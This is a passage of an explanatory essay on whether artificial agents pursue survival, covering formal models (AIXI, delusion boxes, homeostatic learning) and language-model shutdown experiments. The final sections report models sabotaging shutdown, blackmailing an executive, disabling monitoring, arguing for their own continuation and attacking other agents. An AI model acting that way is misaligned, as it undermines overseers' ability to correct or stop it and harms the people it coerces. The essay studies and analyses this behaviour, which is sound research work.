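In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof, but thinks there is something right in the argument. His agents also have randomly generated goals, but their values for different outcomes needn't be independent. He assumes that we have no reason to expect one outcome to matter more than another, that we can't rule out any pattern of values in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Earlier theorems assumed that agents maximise a running total of rewards, whereas Tarsney's agents can value the final outcomes in any way.

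He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose a gardening robot looks after some roses. If it breaks down, the roses have a 0.3 probability of flourishing, 0.4 of struggling and 0.3 of dying. If it keeps working, it can leave the roses alone and get the same probabilities, or change them by watering or poisoning the roses.

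On this view, survival is never worse than death for the robot, whatever it wants for the roses. Tarsney proves that when one option includes every lottery in another, plus others, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first.

He gets a stronger result when the agent can shift the odds at least slightly in every direction. It can then always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it is practically certain to choose survival and will accept some sacrifice or risk for it. This includes a robot gardener that hates roses. If the robot wanted the roses dead and they were certain to die anyway, survival would add nothing, as in the case of the delivered parcel.

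Tarsney says this provides "some vindication" for the claim about survival, but admits it involves some idealisation. A working robot can leave the roses alone, but it can't bring about a world in which the roses flourish and the robot no longer exists. If the robot cares about that difference, it can get something by dying that it can't get by surviving. Gallow looks for problems with the claim in cases like this, because he lets Sia have desires about her own acts and her own death.

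Staying alive also tends to use up resources. If the courier stops to recharge, it can no longer arrive by noon, so recharging changes which lotteries are open to it as well as the size of the range. Tarsney concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs like this, and shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will do.

A version of his example has four possible outcomes and gives the agent two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest should take the first option, because it would then be certain to be content, compared with a five in six chance under the second. An agent that wants only one outcome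 should take the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. We can't say which option an agent will prefer unless we know which kind it is. A robot that could survive only by spending ten years in a bunker might face a similar choice, because the bunker might prevent the worst outcome but also rule out the best.

Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power than about agents in a crowded world where nobody can get it. The same should be true of survival. An agent that could bring about almost anything would lose that power by dying, while one with many capable colleagues who share its goals would lose much less, like the courier with a backup.

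### More likely than what?

The argument that survival makes success more likely leaves out what we should compare survival with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) shows that this comparison is surprisingly hard to specify. He starts from the common view that we have an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of our goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. But "promotes" is hard to define.

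Promoting a goal can't mean making success more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton as long as he doesn't pester anyone about it. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Perhaps we should compare the act with not doing it. Suppose Artie can get the job by emailing either the head of the department or the dean, and that if he doesn't email one he will email the other. Emailing the head makes no difference to his chances, so it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

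We could also compare Artie's chances before and after the act. Once he has the job, he wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance of getting it is about 91 per cent. If he publishes only occasionally, his chance falls to 75 per cent. By this measure, publishing occasionally works against his goal, although it is far better than publishing nothing.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular act. This makes some alarming claims harmless. For example, eating people rather than poison will promote almost any goal a man called Brett has. But we don't need to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face that choice.

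Sharadin uses this against Bostrom's claim that almost any goal would give an agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Extreme resources would help with most goals if the only alternative were having none, but agents will rarely face only those two options, and extreme resources would often help no more than moderate ones. For example, if Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars would help him no more than one dollar.

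Sharadin doesn't discuss survival, but his reasoning applies well to it. To get the gum, he needs to live for the next five minutes, but he doesn't need to live for a thousand years or cross the road in an armoured car. Most goals give an agent a reason to live long enough, and safely enough, to achieve them. A goal with no natural end, such as calculating the digits of pi, may give it a reason to go on indefinitely, though even then extra safety may take more effort than it is worth. Similarly, Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, but would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

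Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. On this view, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all. Recharging doesn't make the world any more like one in which the parcel has arrived, so the courier would have no instrumental reason to recharge. But buying a train ticket wouldn't promote getting to Edinburgh either, so this can't be all there is to promotion, and Sharadin notes that defenders of the view usually add something about probability.

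The comparative account does not change the courier's calculation. The courier always compared recharging with letting itself stop, and its answer changed when stopping became a better option.

### Dropping the goal instead

An agent could also lose its reason to survive by giving up its goal. Bostrom and Omohundro thought that rational agents would usually avoid this, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality.

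Suppose that on Monday night the courier deletes its goal of delivering a parcel on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it leaves the parcel on the shelf. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, it hasn't failed to take the means to one of its goals, because by Tuesday delivering the parcel is no longer one of them.

But the courier did have the goal on Monday, and keeping it was a means to getting the parcel delivered. Whether deleting it was a mistake seems to depend on what the courier wanted. If it wanted the parcel to arrive on Tuesday, it chose on Monday to make that less likely, which looks like a failure of means-rationality. If it only wanted never to fail at a goal it still had, deleting the goal gave it what it wanted. Gallow takes the first view in his model, where Sia judges the future by the desires she has now, which is why he finds a bias towards keeping them.

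Keeping a goal is different from staying alive. The courier with a good backup keeps its goal to the end and lets itself run down to serve that goal. Conversely, Gallow said in discussing his draft that if Sia dies, she hasn't retained her desires, but she hasn't changed them either. Therefore, if the timing argument succeeds, it shows that an agent could delete its only reason for staying alive without being irrational, but not that a rational agent would be indifferent to death.

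### Where the first goal comes from

The calculation works only if the agent already has a goal. If nothing has any value for the agent, *V* is zero, and no increase in the chance of success will give it a reason to recharge. Hume made a similar point about reason. Gallow asks why an intelligent system must have desires at all, when existing technology can play chess without wanting anything, except perhaps in a loose sense. He then sets the question aside and assumes that Sia has some desires. An engineer gave the courier its goal. Even a person can depend on others for their next goal, like the patients who wait for someone to ask them to do things.

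The calculation also depends on accurate beliefs. Suppose the backup robot has broken down and nobody has told the courier. The courier would calculate correctly using a chance of 0.88 when the true figure was 0.2, and run down in the street with the parcel still on board. The girl who could not feel pain similarly lacked information about the broken bone in her foot. An agent that had to work out the value of its own survival before it moved might also be too slow to avoid dangers that a zebrafish larva escapes.

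Built-in responses also fail, as the urge to breathe does for the pilot in thin air. An agent that read its oxygen gauge and understood the number could save itself from a danger its ancestors never faced. So a calculating agent might survive some dangers that kill animals, though it might also die from some that any animal would avoid.

The most serious weakness is that such an agent protects itself only for as long as its current goals require. Suppose the courier gets a new goal every morning, which concerns only that day's parcel. Each evening, after the delivery, it could oil its bearings at a cost of 1. Without oil, it has a one-in-ten chance of seizing up overnight. But the courier never oils them, because the parcel has already arrived and it would gain nothing. It has about a one-in-three chance of still running after ten nights.

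An engineer could solve this by giving the courier a goal that also covered next year's parcels. The courier would then have a good reason to oil its bearings, as long as it kept that goal and understood what the oil was for. Or the engineer could make the courier oil its bearings every night regardless of its goals, which would give it a survival drive.

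## What do ideally rational agents do in models where they can die?

The courier's arithmetic was easy because the example supplied the probabilities. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to estimate them, including the probability that its next action would kill it. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent for such worlds, which he called AIXI.

AIXI alternates between acting and receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. To predict what its actions will bring, it considers every computer program that could be generating its percepts. Simpler programs start with more weight, and programs that predict the percepts badly lose weight. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it,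 but it calculates as well as Ruth's rational being is supposed to, and it has no hunger or fear. In Hume's terms, the reward fills the role of a passion by setting AIXI's aim, and everything else is reason.

### When the percepts stop

Some of the programs that AIXI considers eventually stop producing output. No algorithm can find and remove them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. It might give 0.6 to sunshine and 0.3 to rain, with the missing 0.1 belonging to programs that produce no next percept. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

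Their reason is that AIXI is only a rule for choosing an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. We could instead define death as a state the agent never leaves, in which it gets the same percept and reward for ever. Martin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that if this reward is 0, each plan has the same value under either definition, because missing percepts and zero rewards both add nothing to the total. AIXI therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody specified that value.

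They then consider an agent that already knows how its world works. If its rewards are never negative, and at least one action has positive value, it won't take an action that is certain to kill it at once (Theorem 7). If all its rewards are negative, it will take such an action as soon as it can (Theorem 8).

Suppose the agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 at each. Living is worth 5 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step brings −0.5 and living is worth −5. Dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

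Subtracting the same number from every reward does not normally change what a reward-maximiser does, just as switching from Celsius to kelvin doesn't change which day was the warmest. It matters here because a dead agent receives no rewards to subtract from. If we instead give death an explicit reward of 0 for each of the ten steps, and subtract 1 from those rewards too, dying is worth −10 and living is worth −5, so the agent prefers life by 5, as it did at the start.

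Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this to control a dangerous machine by giving it negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that a suicidal machine would also be a safety risk.

Theorem 7 covers only certain and immediate death, and an agent with positive rewards may still risk death for a larger reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" world with two actions. One safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time it kills the agent before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is then worth 1, while always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if the risky reward were 4, always taking the risk would be worth 4/3, and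 the agent would accept a 50% chance of death at every step.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability has much to do with death, because they know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops producing predictions may just be a bad theory, and its failure to predict anything further is not a prediction that the agent will die. They suggest treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. In the version they work out, the agent assumes the worst outcome that its possible rewards allow.

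If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 for ever, so this agent behaves just like one that expects to die. In the perilous world, the lowest reward is 1. The ignorant agent counts on getting at least 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as its risky actions keep yielding it. The risky plan is now worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so it beats playing safe. With rewards between −1 and 0, by contrast, the agent expects −1 for ever if its percepts stop, so it no longer has any reason to make them stop. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that this pessimism is justified either. But these results mean that Theorem 8 depends on a particular interpretation of the missing probability, as well as on the agent's rationality.

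### The survivor's confidence

AIXI has to learn what its world is like, and this causes a problem that the agent in Theorems 7 and 8 did not have. Suppose a learner begins with two equally likely hypotheses. Either its world is safe, or it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, without warning. It takes one step and is still there. The first hypothesis made this certain and the second made it 90 per cent likely, so the learner's confidence that it is safe rises from 50 to about 53 per cent. After *n* steps its confidence is

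1 / (1 + 0.9*ⁿ*),

which comes to 74 per cent after ten steps, 89 per cent after twenty and over 99 per cent after fifty.

Every learner that survives twenty steps has this 89 per cent confidence, whichever world it is in. In the lethal world, only about 12 per cent of learners get that far. These survivors estimate the risk of the next step at about 1 per cent, when it is really 10 per cent.

Martin and colleagues prove something similar for AIXI. Any risky world has a safe twin, which we get by scaling up the probabilities of the possible percepts until they add up to 1. Theorem 10 shows that AIXI's confidence in the risky world relative to the twin never rises, and that it falls whenever AIXI survives a real risk. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, on the path it is actually following, shrinks towards zero even if the path is dangerous. This is a long-run result,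 and an agent with a 10 per cent risk of dying at every step will almost certainly not survive that long. However, the twenty-step example shows that the agent becomes overconfident much sooner.

The learner's reasoning is sound. If a thousand learners start in safe worlds and a thousand in lethal ones, then after twenty steps all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still alive, so 89 per cent of the survivors are in safe worlds. The 122 reason correctly from misleading evidence when they conclude that their world is probably safe. Their own deaths would have corrected them, but they can't learn from dying.

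This overconfidence applies only to risks the agent takes. Martin and colleagues imagine a world in which AIXI can stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets the same percepts whether or not a jump would kill it, and its beliefs about jumping don't change. It may therefore become sure that it will live forever without becoming sure that it would survive a jump.

So an agent without an inborn fear can learn about some dangers but not others. It can learn by trial and error if a danger sometimes only injures it, or by watching others die. A designer could also connect AIXI's sensors to its reward, so that damage lowered the reward, much as pain does for most people. But trial and error can't teach an agent about a danger that kills outright, such as the carbon monoxide that Ned couldn't smell.

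The designer could instead make AIXI suspicious from the start, but if it can revise that suspicion like any other belief, surviving will gradually remove it. If the learner in the example began by thinking the lethal world 999 times as likely as the safe one, it would come to think the two equally likely after surviving about 66 steps.

Animals have an advantage here because, although a dead rat learns nothing, its death affects which dispositions the next generation inherits. A laboratory rat that has never met a fox but freezes at the smell of one benefits from deaths it did not witness. This gives Omar a better argument than his original one. An inborn fear may not only make an animal care about danger but also give it information that no individual could safely collect.

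### Agents with editable programs

In the models so far, the world could kill an agent only by cutting off its percepts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) puts the agent's program inside the world, where other things can alter it, and a separate processor runs whatever program is there. In this model, an agent dies when something replaces its program with one that does not pursue the original agent's aims.

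They also give the agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its percepts before it receives them. A robot that gained control of the wiring behind its reward signal would have one. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent, whose rewards run from 0 to 1, would use the box to set every reward to 1. If it expected an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it would do this by the time it was two-thirds sure that the box worked.

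From then on, nothing in the world can increase its reward, but something could still replace its program. Suppose the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that does the same thing whatever happens and sets the box so that the reward is always 0. The agent now gets 1 at every step while its program is intact and 0 afterwards. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program and which therefore scores 1 and 0 in the same circumstances. They conclude in Statement 6 that the two agents will behave identically, so the first will protect its program even though its designer gave it no survival drive.

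Ring and Orseau put three other kinds of agent in the same position.

| Agent | What it tries to get | What it does with the box | Why it needs its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | High rewards | Sets its reward to 1 | To keep the rewards coming |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, once | Fakes the observations | To reach the goal, or fake it |
| Prediction-seeking | Percepts it predicted correctly | Makes its percepts predictable | To keep them predictable |
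| Knowledge-seeking | Percepts that rule out hypotheses about the world | Avoids relying on it | To go on learning |

The reward-seeker can change its reward and still see everything else, including threats to its program. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't deceive themselves and watch for danger at the same time. Whenever the prediction-seeker looks at the real world, it sees things it failed to predict, which it is trying to avoid. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then fake its success.

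The knowledge-seeker learns nothing from percepts that it has written itself. Like the courier, it values survival as a means to an end. It tries to stay intact because a simpleton would choose its actions badly and learn little. Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that it can't be reduced to a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

The pure survival agent can learn from its own temporary death, but this makes it too cautious. Suppose one of its actions deletes its program for a single step, after which the world restores it. According to Statement 5, after some point the agent never tries that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would never find out. AIXI cannot learn this way, so it is not cautious enough.

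Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and give proofs only where they can. Statement 6 covers an agent that already knows its world and faces only one possible replacement. They think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly.

Whether the agent resists being replaced depends on what its replacement would do. If the simpleton kept the box set to 1, the reward would continue, and the original agent would have no reason to resist. *Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry edited by AlexMennen and others, describes an offer of more reward than the agent could get in any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility-maximising agent would accept. If it had misunderstood the offer, it would get very little and could no longer do anything about it.

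In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion about agents that can change their own goals. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to make every outcome count as a complete success. If the agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have at the time, it will make the change. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it will then care only about surviving to enjoy its success. But they add that it might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and they don't work out which conditions would lead to which result.

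The chess player will keep its present goal if it judges the future by that goal, as Gallow's Sia does, and foresees how changing the goal would affect its play. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with both features makes only harmless changes to itself. AIXI lacks the second feature.

### A player outside the game

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't think that the game contains him. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly contrasts two characters. Alexei chooses inputs to a universe from outside it, whereas Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, and her choice is just another fact about that world.

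AIXI is in Alexei's position, so it can represent only part of what might happen to it. It can consider a program that stops producing percepts after an anvil falls, because a game can end, but not that the anvil will damage the way it makes decisions. Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI assumes its future versions will go on maximising.

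Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent ignores how its actions affect its own later choices, it can value a plan that wrecks its program exactly as highly as the same plan without the damage. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. A rover that ignored such effects would drive into the rock if it expected to get a slightly better photograph by doing so.

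The rover may have every reason to go on existing, and all its rewards may be positive, but it dies because it doesn't know that its computer is inside the rover. To survive, it needs either a correct belief about where its thinking happens or a built-in habit of steering around rocks; a stronger wish to live wouldn't help.

The belief is hard to add because AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way. AIXI itself can't be approximated in that way, so it can't consider a world that contains an AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXIs in the same world, where neither would consider the true world because it contains the other.

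One of several proposed repairs, from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both the agent and its possible worlds access to a device called a reflective oracle, so that the agent no longer falls outside the worlds it can consider. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power. They also examine a simpler idea, letting AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. They prove that this can fail even in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a repeat. Whether it would ever choose such a sequence is an open question.

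An agent that does understand that it is part of the world must also decide how far to trust its own later decisions. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press it or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Both seem acceptable, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so the button is never pressed. A robot with no deadline could put off a repair in the same way. But an agent that isn't allowed to trust its later self's reasoning may be unable to justify even an obviously safe change to its program. Fallenstein and Soares offer only partial solutions.

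### Evidence from agents that nobody can build

Ring and Orseau use uncomputable agents because only these can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of what computable agents could do. If such an agent walks off a cliff, it must have had the wrong rewards, the wrong hypotheses or unlucky evidence, rather than too little computation.

That makes these models a good test of claims about rationality. Ruth's claim fails for the informed version of AIXI in Theorem 7, which avoids certain death without any emotion. Someone who claimed the opposite, that every rational being must want to live, would have to explain the same agent's behavior after we subtracted 1 from its rewards, a change that makes its reasoning neither better nor worse.

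The models are much less useful for predicting how long a real agent would last. Whoever writes the example decides how dangerous the world is and what counts as dying. Martin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like theirs, because computable agents may differ in ways their analysis leaves out. One difference is that AIXI can weigh infinitely many programs between one percept and the next without using any energy, whereas a robot with a low battery uses up some of its remaining power by deciding what to do.

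## What do artificial agents do with and without a survival drive?

A robot with a low battery has no time to weigh infinitely many programs, but it could learn from experience to recharge early if running low counted as bad for it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how animals might learn this way. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, and the programmer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin instead calculate the reward from the needs of the agent's body.

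### Hunger as a number

Suppose an agent has one need, energy, with a set point of 100. In this model, its drive is the distance between its energy and the set point, and its reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls. At energy 60, the drive is 40. Food that adds 20 energy reduces the drive to 20, so the reward is +20. If the agent's energy is already 100, the same food raises the drive from 0 to 20, so the reward is −20. At energy 90, the reward is 0 because the food moves the agent from 10 below the set point to 10 above it.

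This simple version makes a mouthful of food worth as much to a slightly hungry agent as to a starving one. Keramati and Gutkin can correct this by letting the drive grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, going from 60 to 80 earns 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, while going from 80 to 100 earns only 400. Their general formula also combines several needs, such as energy and temperature:

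drive = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Here each *h* is the current level of something the body regulates and each *s* is its set point. The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises. In the first example both are 1, and in the second *n* is 4 and *m* is 2.

An agent that collects these rewards doesn't necessarily keep its body steady. Suppose its energy falls from 100 to 20 and then it eats until it is back at 100. With the simple version of the drive, it earns −80 and then +80, for a total of zero, the same as if it had stayed at 100. On any path, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, however close the agent came to starving in between. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this problem. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much for each step it is delayed, falling to 20 and recovering earns −80 + 72 = −8, so the agent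 prefers to stay fed. With discounting, the plan that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points, with earlier deviations counting for more.

Agents like this can also learn to act before they need anything. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent, which could either start a warming response or do nothing, learned to do the same.

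The reward still depends on energy or temperature, not on survival itself. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, paired an agent that had food with a partner that had none. The first agent could eat the food or give it to the partner, who could only wait. The simulation stopped for both if either stayed hungry for ten steps in a row, so sharing would have kept the first agent going longer. But it rarely shared, even when it could see its partner's energy level, because its drive depended only on its own energy. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half the partner's drive to its own.

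An agent also has to notice what it needs. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, active inference, in which an agent acts to make its observations match the ones it prefers, such as a full stomach. The agents searched a small grid for food and water, and died if they ran out of either. One agent read each of its internal signals correctly 65 per cent of the time. Another had the same total accuracy, but read the signal for its most urgent need correctly 90 per cent of the time and the others about 57 per cent. The second agent survived to the end of 41 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent for the first. A third agent, which concentrated on its least urgent need, did worse than either. All three had the same needs, so knowing that an agent has a survival drive does not help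 much in predicting how long it will last.

Other researchers hope to give machines' internal states a larger role. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the theory and suggests applying it to autonomous robots. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) would let a machine's internal state influence how much it explores and what goals it sets.

### Robots that can get hurt

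In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that could sense threats to their own existence. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they thought robots lack feelings partly because people keep them charged and repaired, which leaves the robots nothing to worry about. They suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. They expected such a robot to find its own ways of dealing with danger, and perhaps to become more generally intelligent as a result. To protect people from self-protecting robots, they proposed the rules "Feel good" and "Feel empathy."

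It isn't clear that these feelings would be more than control signals. A signal that registers damage and changes what the robot does next would be enough to protect it. In the simulations by Yoshida and Man, the agent's "interoception" is a number fed into a neural network, and we can explain why the agent eats without supposing that it feels anything. Damasio himself distinguishes programmes of action from feelings, which implies that a robot could have such programmes without feelings.

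Man and Damasio did want more than this. They wanted robots to represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. But soft skin and good sensors wouldn't show that they had succeeded. Someone could reply that feeling simply is the representation of a body that can come to harm, in which case the robot would have feelings by definition. It would repair the cut either way, so watching it wouldn't tell us who was right. (Whether an agent needs a vulnerable body in order to be an agent is a separate question.)

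### Telling a language model that it will be shut down

A language model is a program that developers train to predict enormous amounts of human text, then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. It has no evolved instincts and no body that gets hungry. It continues to exist because a company has reasons to keep it running. Yet some language models have interfered with attempts to switch them off.

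In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 with one. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models nearly always complied. When Palisade later made it clearer that shutdown took priority over everything else, most of the resistant models resisted less, but xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Models also resisted more when they were told that they would never run again.

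In tests that year, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm, where they discovered that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for a model to reach its assigned goal. Chin reports that most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar, and that telling them not to made this less common but did not prevent it. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) puts the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 at 96 per cent. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The exercise was therefore a poor guide to how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

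These experiments show that the behaviour can happen, but researchers disagree about why. The table compares the main explanations with a survival drive.

| Explanation | When the model should resist | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is pursuing its assigned task | While the task is unfinished and shutdown would prevent it from finishing | Resistance after the task is finished |
| Its instructions are unclear | When nobody has said whether the task or the shutdown comes first | Resistance despite a clear order of priority |
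| It is imitating human writing | When its situation resembles a story in which a character would resist | No change when someone tells the story differently |
| It has a survival drive | Whenever it expects to stop existing | Ready compliance when it has nothing to lose but its existence |

### Finishing the maths

Researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined Palisade's test in 2025, using a stricter standard that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. In the original version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7 per cent of runs. With a warning that it should allow itself to be shut down, it complied in 84 per cent. When the researchers told it plainly that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, and it did so in another 1,000 even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini,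 also complied every time under these clearer instructions.

The researchers then moved the shutdown to after the maths, and all three models complied every time, even without the clearer instructions. Finishing the maths should have made no difference to models that were trying to survive. The result fits models that were trying to do the maths and, like the courier after its parcel has arrived, had no further reason to stay on.

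The researchers concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous. This is probably right, but the models could still have been pursuing their task. An employee might misjudge the priorities and work through a fire drill because she wants to finish her work, then leave as soon as her manager says that the drill comes first. The instrumental argument implies only that an agent will have a reason to keep going, and a clear order can outweigh that reason. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, found that the strength of the goal matters too. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests when it had a strongly worded goal, and in less than 1 per cent without one.

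Palisade's clearer instructions didn't work as well as Google DeepMind's, and the Google DeepMind team confirmed this when they tried Palisade's wording. So neither result shows that clear instructions will always work. The models may also have doubted that the threat was real. In a third of the original-version runs where Gemini failed to comply, Gemini mentioned in its written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

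Task pursuit is a weaker explanation for one of Palisade's findings. The models resisted shutdown more when they would never run again, even though a shutdown interrupts the maths just as much either way. A survival drive would explain this, but so would imitation, because people write about a permanent ending very differently from a short break.

### Learning from stories

Anthropic came to favour imitation as the explanation for its blackmail results. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It had also considered whether later training accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic says that training on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved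 the model's behaviour even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Chin reports that the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with training of this kind, and that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on replies which argued that shutting an assistant down would lose its accumulated context and unfinished work. The models then made similar arguments for their own continuation in new scenarios about shutdown and replacement.

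So the right text can weaken the behaviour or produce it. This doesn't prove that science fiction caused the behaviour, since a remedy can work whatever caused the problem. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier questionnaires in which models showed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback, an increase that stories alone would not explain.

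Imitation explains one result that self-protection can't. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested the models might be reproducing a human tendency to protect loved ones, or even strangers. They also considered whether the models had a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Starving on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language models something like bodily needs. Each model controlled a character on a grid. The character used up energy at every step, gained energy by finding food, and died when its energy ran out. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the models to survive. When two characters were starving next to each other with no food in reach, GPT-4o attacked the other character in 83 per cent of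 trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials.

Adding one sentence telling GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game cut its attack rate to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its usual aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct and not just game-playing. I think the result supports imitation at least as well, because the character faced the same death under the same rules and only the kind of story had changed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the extra sentence. The rates are also consistent with only six trials for each model and condition, in which case 83 per cent means five out of six.

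The other experiment is more useful because it put the task in conflict with survival. The models had to fetch treasure, but poison lay in the way, and the instructions warned that stepping on it would soon kill them. An agent that cared only about the treasure would step on the poison, since that was the only way to reach it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. GPT-4o did so only a third of the time, although it always went for the treasure when the path was safe.

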